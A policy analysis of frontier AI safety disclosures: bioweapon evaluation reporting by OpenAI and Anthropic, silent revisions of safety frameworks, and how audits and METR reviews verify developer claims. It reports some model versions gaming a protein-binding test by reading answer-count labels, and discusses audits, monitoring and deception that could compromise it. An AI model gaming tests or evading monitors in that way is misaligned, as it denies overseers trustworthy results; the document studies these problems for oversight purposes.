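Both companies now publish a threshold for each automated test of whether a model can help with known biological weapons, and both compare the model's VCT result with those of human experts. OpenAI also gives the number of questions in each of its four tests and describes the experts. But neither company publishes a sample question, and OpenAI describes its elicitation for these tests only in general terms, saying it tried various methods, including different prompts and supporting software, "where relevant".

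Readers have to infer some of the missing information. Astra's 55.78% can't come from a single run through 322 questions, since 179 right answers would give 55.59% and 180 would give 55.90%. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs, but it should report this directly.

Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of which model version it tested. It writes in its summary that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1, but a few pages later it writes that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, because the model's refusals had lowered its results on some tests, including the group that contains the VCT. Where it reports the VCT result, Anthropic doesn't specify which version scored 58%.

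Anthropic had also updated its software for running the VCT, and it helpfully reports old and new results for two earlier models. With the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56%, but with the new software Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which is plausible because one run through 322 questions has a standard error of nearly three points. But a journalist who saw only one set of results could easily have reported that one model was better.

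The cards don't establish whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 has more virology knowledge. Mythos 5.1 scores higher if Astra's refusals count as failures and lower if they count as successes. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on the VCT and left out refusals, it scored 57.8%. OpenAI reports that this was the highest VCT score SecureBio had seen, although Anthropic's figures for two of its own models are slightly higher.

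This uncertainty doesn't matter for some decisions. Both models score far above either human benchmark, so a regulator deciding whether they need strong biological safeguards would reach the same answer under any of these rules. The choice of human benchmark matters more for weaker models. A model that scored 25% would pass Anthropic's benchmark but not OpenAI's, even though both benchmarks come from the same study of 36 virologists.

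### A public list of judgement calls

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers present value judgements as technical methods, citing OpenAI's treatment of refusals. Scoring a refusal requires deciding whether it is worse to overestimate a dangerous ability or to miss one. Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that the system card does not identify it as a value judgement.

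She proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers have to make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. For each point, a developer would record its decision and the principles behind it. The AI Office wouldn't prescribe these decisions, but it could see which companies made similar choices, notice when one repeatedly differed from the others, and ask why. The taxonomy could go into the next revision of the EU Code of Practice, and a first version could draw on public documents.

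Templates can leave important choices unexplained. A developer filling in a form may not realise that it has made a choice, and if each company decides which choices to explain, readers can't compare their disclosures. A regulator that asked every developer to explain the same list of decisions, including how refusals count, could quickly compare their answers.

The criticism of OpenAI is a little harsh. OpenAI gave its reason for adjusting the score, called the adjusted score an upper limit, and published the unadjusted score beside it. The two scores help readers compare results more than a statement of principle would. If a company explained why it counted refusals as successes but published only the adjusted score, readers would understand the choice but still couldn't compare the result with a rival's. The taxonomy would work better if developers also had to report how much the result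 changes under the main alternative.

It would also need frequent updates, because the judgement that matters most in a new model's tests may be one that nobody has listed yet. Some of Martino Lena's examples concern more than measurement, such as Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Recording such a decision may help the AI Office hold a company to account, but it won't make test scores comparable.

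### Poor tests and different threats

Developers could object that requiring comparable disclosures would lock in bad tests. The 2026 cards contain good evidence for this objection. OpenAI is retiring a protein-binding test partly because some versions of its model worked out how many right answers each question had. The test's software contained a label that included "single_true". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, even at its lowest effort setting, and OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA past screening, because it doubts that a high score means the DNA would work. If a regulator had made these tests compulsory in 2025, developers might still be reporting them as their main evidence.

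The best response is to standardise what developers report about their tests, as STREAM does, rather than which tests they run. When a developer replaces a test, it can also run the old and new versions on the same models at least once, so readers can see how the scores relate. Anthropic did this with the VCT. OpenAI published results from the two biology tests it was retiring one last time, alongside results from their replacements.

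An overlap doesn't help if the test itself is flawed. Astra scored 0% on the protein-binding test and its predecessor scored 7.6%, but it is hard to learn anything from the change because the test leaked information about its answers. In such cases the developer should state that the trend has ended and start a new one, because the old comparison was misleading.

The objection that companies use different threat models is harder to answer. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering process without people. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers a model that could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need. A model could help an expert a great deal without being able to replace such a specialist, so it might cross OpenAI's threshold but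 not Anthropic's. Putting both companies' conclusions on one scale would hide their disagreement about which threats to worry about.

Developers also release models in different ways. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, results from tests with safeguards on are relevant to the model's risk. If it publishes the weights, attackers can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so those results are much less reassuring. Requiring every company to test with safeguards on would produce uniform reports that made the two situations look alike.

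A small set of shared tests, run under the same conditions, would leave room for these differences because each developer could add tests that fit its own view of the threat. Ideally, one outside organisation would run the shared tests on everyone's models, as already happens for some risks. For example, the security company Gray Swan tests how well models resist instructions hidden in web pages and other material they read. The commentary on Astra's card praises such resistance as a safety measure that works across companies, and calls for Anthropic and OpenAI to collaborate on more such measures.

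Developers may train their models to do well on any shared test, so the organisation running it would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Shared tests also compare abilities rather than risks. They could help a regulator choose which of several models to examine first, but the regulator would not be able to judge whether a release was acceptable without the developer's account of who might misuse the model and what would stop them.

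## Telling what changed between versions

Readers also need to compare a developer's framework with its earlier versions. In August 2025, xAI committed in its framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, could challenge this because xAI had published a number. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, looked for an account of the change from xAI and found none, so someone who reads only the current framework wouldn't know the limit had existed.

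If a developer can change a commitment without anyone noticing, nobody can safely rely on it. A regulator might decide not to act on a model because of a commitment the developer has since dropped. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether developers followed their frameworks, and an auditor who reads only the latest version will hold the developer to its current commitments.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to loosen a commitment. Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't make a dangerous enough model safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous abilities, according to Gallagher. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But a strict promise that distorts test results could be worse for readers than a weaker one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier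 Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a new text may reflect what a company has learned, or may not reflect any change in its practice. Stelling and colleagues complain that without a changelog or stated reasons, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening.

### Justifications, enumerations and redlines

A developer can explain a revision in three ways. A justification gives the reasons for it. An enumeration lists each change and whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline is the full text with every deletion and addition marked.

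When Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, it announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. In the previous version, the threshold for models that speed up AI research covered a model that could make AI progress substantially faster, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024, as well as one that had already done so. The new version covers only a model that people have already used to do this, and it compares the speed with "historical rates" without giving a number.

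A reader of that announcement would learn that the thresholds had changed but would probably guess that they had become more precise. A redline would have shown the deleted number. A list of changes would have needed an entry such as "research threshold: removed the example of doubling and the 2020–2024 baseline; weaker".

The last word of that entry is debatable, because without the number, Google DeepMind could also decide that a smaller speed-up counts. Zhu treats the change as a weakening, which seems right overall, since the company has more room to decide that a model hasn't reached the threshold.

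### How Zhu measured silent changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven of the twelve had revised their frameworks at least once, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment.

The twelve revisions contained 710 commitments, counting everything from "we must" to "we may". Zhu classified each as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated to a companion document or a non-binding section. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counted as weakened.

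Zhu calls a change material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what happens after a bad result. This test is more mechanical than asking whether the change could affect a reader's decision, so it probably includes some changes few readers would care about, but two people can apply it to the same text and mostly agree.

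The next step was to ask what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, without comparing the two texts. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the developer mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft changed its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, but its changelog mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence". A change is silent if the developer gave an account of the revision but didn't refer to the change at all.

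Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, partly announced 134 and left 118 silent. Zhu calculates two rates:

- Strict rate: (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%
- Lenient rate: 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The strict rate counts a partly announced change as silent, because the reader still has to find out what happened. The lenient rate does not, because the developer pointed to roughly the right place.

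| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
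| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions are all xAI's. Zhu leaves them out of both rates because xAI published no account of what changed. This is consistent with the definition but makes the industry look better, since xAI's readers learned even less. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

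Long explanations didn't ensure that developers announced every material change. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, but 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced or only partly announced. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest strict rate. Lists did slightly better than prose, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, but with so few revisions the difference could easily be chance.

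Zhu also found lower strict rates where developers published more separate items, with a rank correlation of −0.58. The correlation shrinks to −0.13 when measured with items per change, so it is weak evidence that a longer list helps.

The evidence for redlines is more direct, though it comes from a single case. Anthropic published a redline of its small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it shows all five material changes. A reader who saw only the company's two written summaries would have missed one change and learned only vaguely about another.

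### Weaker promises and vaguer announcements

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in one revision. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%.

Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. The difference nearly disappears under the lenient reading, at 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to omit a strengthening completely as a weakening, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. A campaigner reading a changelog could therefore check the old text when an entry names a topic without indicating whether the change was a strengthening or a weakening.

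Some commitments were weakened without any notice. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second version keeps only a clause that lets OpenAI decide whether to use outside evaluators. OpenAI listed twelve changes in that version's changelog, but not this one.

Other developers were open about major retreats. Meta wrote in its 2026 changelog that its response to a "high" risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The AI Safety Index's reviewers still accused both companies of "moving the goalposts", as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But because the companies had disclosed the changes, critics could debate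 them without first having to find them.

### How far to trust the figures

Language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu checked 244 of them individually and spot-checked the rest. Zhu also had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 rows where any repeat disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently, and Zhu had also written the rules and proposed the hypothesis.

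The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% during these checks. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many "silent" changes as partly announced. The 30% figure therefore depends heavily on how specific a hint must be to count. Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50 commitments. They usually agreed with Zhu about which changes were silent, but agreed much less about which were announced and which were only partly announced.

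Anthropic, which makes Claude, made 165 of the 392 changes. Its strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of bias in its favour in the models' coding. Repeating the work with human coders or another company's model would be a good test for such bias.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the documents. If five commitments in a section changed and the changelog mentions the section once, a reader may count one announcement or several omissions. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments and treated a section as announced if the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%.

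Eight revisions are too few to rank companies with confidence. There is also no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high, or whether banks, for example, do any better when they revise their risk policies.

Zhu warns that leaving a change out of a changelog does not show an intention to conceal it. Changelog writers may be proudest of the new measures, or may think in broad themes and not notice every sentence that changed. Zhu thinks the tendency to be vague about weakenings fits theories of organisations that display rules without being bound by them, but the study has no evidence about what anyone at the companies was thinking. No developer seems to have replied publicly to the study.

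### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification" or require the developer to list the changes or keep the old version online. A company that weakened 30 commitments could still comply by publishing the new version with a paragraph about adapting to new evidence.

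The EU asks for more, but mainly for the regulator's benefit. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to attach a changelog to every update of their framework, "describing how and why" it changed, with a version number and date. They must also include a changelog when they update their Model Reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

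Requiring signatories to explain how a framework changed is better than California's requirement to explain only why, but a signatory could still argue that "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" is enough. The AI Office receives every update unredacted and can compare the versions itself, but the public may see only a summary.

Zhu found no sign that the Californian duty had reduced silence about changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law had no effect, but the result is consistent with the law not requiring a list of changes. Zhu also counted 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision and found no account of them. If any of them amounted to a material modification under SB 53, xAI had to publish a justification by the end of July.

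Anthropic has the best record of the group, but its record also shows what the current duties don't cover. It has published redlines for five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its long account of that revision omitted some changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

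Anthropic also uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. It introduced the framework in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), where it described the older policy as voluntary and wrote that the law ensures that transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Gallagher objects that the detailed promises are now in the non-binding policy, while the binding framework is vague.

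Anthropic publishes a changelog for its compliance framework, though SB 53 doesn't require one. In the June 2026 entry, it wrote that it had revised a threshold for AI sabotage and automated research "to better reflect the underlying threat model". Readers learn which threshold changed and why, but not whether Anthropic raised or lowered it. They can't find out by comparing versions either, because the three earlier ones were no longer available on Anthropic's portal when Zhu collected the documents.

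### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Developers would still need to justify each change, because a list doesn't show whether they had a good reason for it.

Listing the changes seems to take little work. The eight revisions with accounts of what changed contained 49 material changes on average, and the people who drafted them already had both versions. If each entry takes half an hour, which is a guess, a typical list would take about 25 hours. A bigger problem is that lawyers may resist publishing a list of every weakened promise. Developers might respond by revising less often, even when a revision would help, or by writing vaguer frameworks with fewer commitments to list.

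A developer could also comply in form only. It could bury an important weakening among dozens of trivial entries, describe it as a clarification, or decide that it wasn't material. It could move a promise into another document and list the move as reorganisation. California's ban on materially misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might apply to a developer that listed a weakening as a strengthening, but probably not to one whose list was merely unhelpful.

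Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, which seems too generous. A redline worked well for Anthropic's version 3.1, which had only 15 marked passages, six of them editorial. In a complete rewrite, nearly everything would be marked, and readers would again have to work out which edits mattered. Zhu acknowledges that a developer could mark every edit without flagging the material ones. Requiring both a redline and a list of material changes would be better, with the old and new wording beside each entry in the list so that readers can judge the direction of each change themselves.

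Even a complete list of changes to a framework's text would miss changes in how the developer interprets it. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pointed to a clarification in the model's system card, but the framework's wording hadn't changed. A regulator could capture changes in interpretation by treating any published reinterpretation of a commitment as a revision.

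### Outside trackers

Several groups already watch for changes that developers don't announce. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs edits to AI companies' policies and apparent violations of them. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, a commercial tracker, covers 59 AI platforms, though its records include privacy policies and terms of use as well as safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks and when each was last updated, so readers can learn from it that a new version exists but not what it contains.

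Trackers can catch revisions that a changelog requirement would miss because the developer didn't disclose them. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But version 1.1 of Meta's framework originally covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones. In early 2025, Meta replaced it with a text that covered only models that exceeded them, so two people citing version 1.1 could have been describing different policies.

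This work requires the old texts. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. Language models can now do much of the comparison, so a rule that developers keep every dated version online would let outsiders draft their own lists of changes at very little cost to the companies. A developer's own list would still be useful, because the company couldn't later say that outsiders had misread the change.

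## Verifiability and what outsiders can check

Comparing two versions of a framework shows what a developer promised, but someone has to check the developer's statements against the facts to find out whether it kept the promise. People who call a safety report "verified" may mean that someone has answered any of four different questions.

| Question | Can a public reader settle it alone? | What else it takes |
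|---|---|---|
| Does the document say what the law requires? | Usually, if the document is public | A regulator's or court's view where the law is vague |
| Did the developer do what it says it did? | Seldom | Internal records, logs and interviews |
| Is the test result correct? | Sometimes, for a public test on a released model | The version the developer tested, its software and the questions |
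| Does the result support the safety conclusion? | Only in part, because unpublished evidence may fill a gap in the argument | The unpublished evidence and expert judgement |

Anyone can check whether a small developer's transparency report contains California's seven required items. Compliance is harder to check when a rule asks for a description without saying how detailed it must be. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice, for instance, must describe in their Model Reports how they intend a model to behave. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, suggests that the AI Office look for omissions by comparing this description with the company's advertisements and its own tests. If a company advertises that its model can work autonomously, it presumably has intentions about autonomy, and the description should include them. Outsiders can see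 the advertisements, but they can't make the comparison because the Model Report is confidential.

A developer's conduct is much harder to check from outside. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. A reader probably could not have discovered the gap in filtering from the company's earlier public documents.

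Outsiders can expose a false statement with public evidence more easily than they can confirm a true one. Gallagher needed only one figure above xAI's limit on dishonesty to challenge the company, but a figure below the limit would have proved much less if no outsider could check how xAI had measured it.

### Checks that need little access

Anyone with an account can run a public test on a released model and compare the score with the one in the system card. A large difference would be worth asking about, but it wouldn't prove the developer wrong, because the developer may have tested a helpful-only version or connected the model to better software. Outsiders often can't repeat the tests on biological weapons, because the questions are private and the safeguards block the answers.

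STREAM accepts an attestation in place of dangerous details. Readers then learn that an independent party has seen the hidden material, but they learn whether it supports the developer's conclusion only if that party assessed this too.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Outside reviewers can assess a developer's whole argument. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that set out its case on how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed parts of several. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what such reviews can and can't do.

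In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software.

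METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. It had several objections:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have thought the chance was 45%, and the result would have looked the same.
- The survey's title and opening told staff that it was for deciding whether to rule out a danger level, which may have nudged them towards doing so.
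- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up only with those five. METR had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations.
- AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. For example, models might run every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

METR also found that Anthropic had wrongly written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, when one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, so it dropped those two objections from an updated version of its review. It kept its other objections because editing the report couldn't fix a badly designed survey.

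In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It also found that Anthropic had described its evidence accurately, apart from the missing answer. Readers who saw only an "independently reviewed" label would not have learned how accurate the description was or that the evidence was inadequate.

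Outsiders have no evidence from public use when a model hasn't been released. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer of an unreleased model would need much better evidence from the developer to reach the same conclusion.

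The review of the automation section was also late. METR published it in May 2026, and it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

Developers mostly decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), although METR later reviewed two sections.

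### Government testing

A government tester can handle classified information about weapons and doesn't rely on developers for income. But without legal powers, it still needs the developer's cooperation. Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and Google has not said when the institute tested Gemini 2.5. Even when readers know that a government tested a model, they may not know what it found.

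The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can evaluate a model whether or not the developer volunteers. Europe also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can go deeper than a review of a report or a short test of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The auditor largely trusts what the company says at a low level, but assumes at the highest level that it may be trying to deceive the auditor.

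| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
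| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety arguments, test logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
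| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that the designers never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Readers would learn something about one model under one set of tests, but little about the company. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure, which would give readers some evidence that the company did what it said.

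AAL-2 still depends on sampling. Suppose a developer misreported 3 of its 60 tests and an auditor repeats 10 of them, chosen at random. The auditor has about a 43% chance of catching at least one misreported result. Repeating 30 tests would raise that to 88%. If the developer chooses the sample, the auditor may catch nothing even if it repeats many tests.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the best of current practice and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments starting soon.

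METR has since done work that resembles the two lower levels. Its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) was close to AAL-1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and also had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Their access was similar to AAL-2,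 but they studied only one question, while an AAL-2 audit should also look at the company's practices more broadly.

Even an AAL-4 audit wouldn't fully settle whether a model is safe. Auditors can establish that a company ran its tests honestly and hid nothing, but experts may still disagree about whether those tests measure the danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

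### Secrecy and the confidential channel

Developers can't publish everything an auditor needs. A precise account of how a company monitors its models would help someone trying to evade the monitoring, and details of its training methods would help its rivals. Anthropic gave similar reasons for confidentiality in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Verification therefore requires someone outside the company to see the full material in confidence and report their conclusions to the public.

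With independent review, outsiders place much of their trust in the reviewer instead of the developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

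METR's terms have varied a good deal between pieces of work. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another section of the August Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and for that review they saw only the internal version of the report.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | What happened |
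|---|---|---|---|
| Automation section, February report (published in May) | A confidential supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Information from Anthropic and 10 business days of access | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment section, August report (October) | The internal report | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
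| Speed of AI research (November) | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR had the most access in the study that was most heavily redacted. This is natural, because a reviewer who sees only a report has fewer secrets to reveal. But it means readers have to take the most on trust when the reviewer is best informed.

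A veto is worse than a redaction because readers can see that a passage is missing, but may never hear of a review that the developer blocked. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so a veto would at least have left people wondering where the review was. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them.

The confidential channel can also reveal that a public version is misleading. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in the private version was only just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would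 have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone reading only the public report in August could have missed how close Anthropic's estimate was to a doubling.

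Reviewers can also judge whether redactions are justified. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. The public can't make that judgement without seeing the hidden text.

The redaction rules in California's SB 53 support this kind of checking. Developers must justify their redactions, so readers know that something is missing and roughly why. Developers must also keep the originals for five years. If a model later causes harm, the attorney general could seek the original in a lawsuit and compare what the company knew with what it published. That possibility gives developers a reason not to use redactions to hide embarrassing results.

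The unredacted original is useful only if someone reads it, and SB 53 doesn't require anyone to. The law also doesn't require a developer to say whether its safety conclusion depends on the redacted material, as METR does. Requiring this would add little burden and would help a regulator decide which redactions to ask about.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would attest that it is fair. If a company refused an auditor access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company. Illinois's law is weaker on access to the report, since the state receives a redacted copy.

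Evaluators who test a model on the developer's servers normally have to send it their questions, and the developer could keep those questions and train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which the auditing institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. Google could hide only approved parts of its code, and the hardware supplied cryptographic evidence about what was running on it. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, but the method could let outsiders reuse a secret test on many companies' models, which would make the results easier to compare.

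### The missing check in SB 53

Critics of SB 53 think it imposes duties on developers without giving anyone the job of checking compliance. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* gives the law the second-lowest of four ratings for accountability, citing the lack of mandatory independent audits.

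The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits this description, since it began when a watchdog group compared two public documents. If OpenAI had broken a promise about something it didn't publish, the group would have had nothing to compare. Whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, could fill some of that gap, but regulators can't count on one coming forward when needed.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and writers from several organisations, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under SB 53, government bodies can verify what companies disclose, and lawmakers can use the findings to write better laws.

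This is a good answer to people who wanted California to prescribe tests in 2025, but it is less convincing on verification. A state official who reads a developer's confidential summary of internal risks hasn't verified it. The writers seem to recognise the problem, since they say California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

In September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessors. One requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, and the other sets up a public register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts whether to require evaluators inside the leading companies (Johnson, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). The Assure Act, a bill proposed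 in December, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

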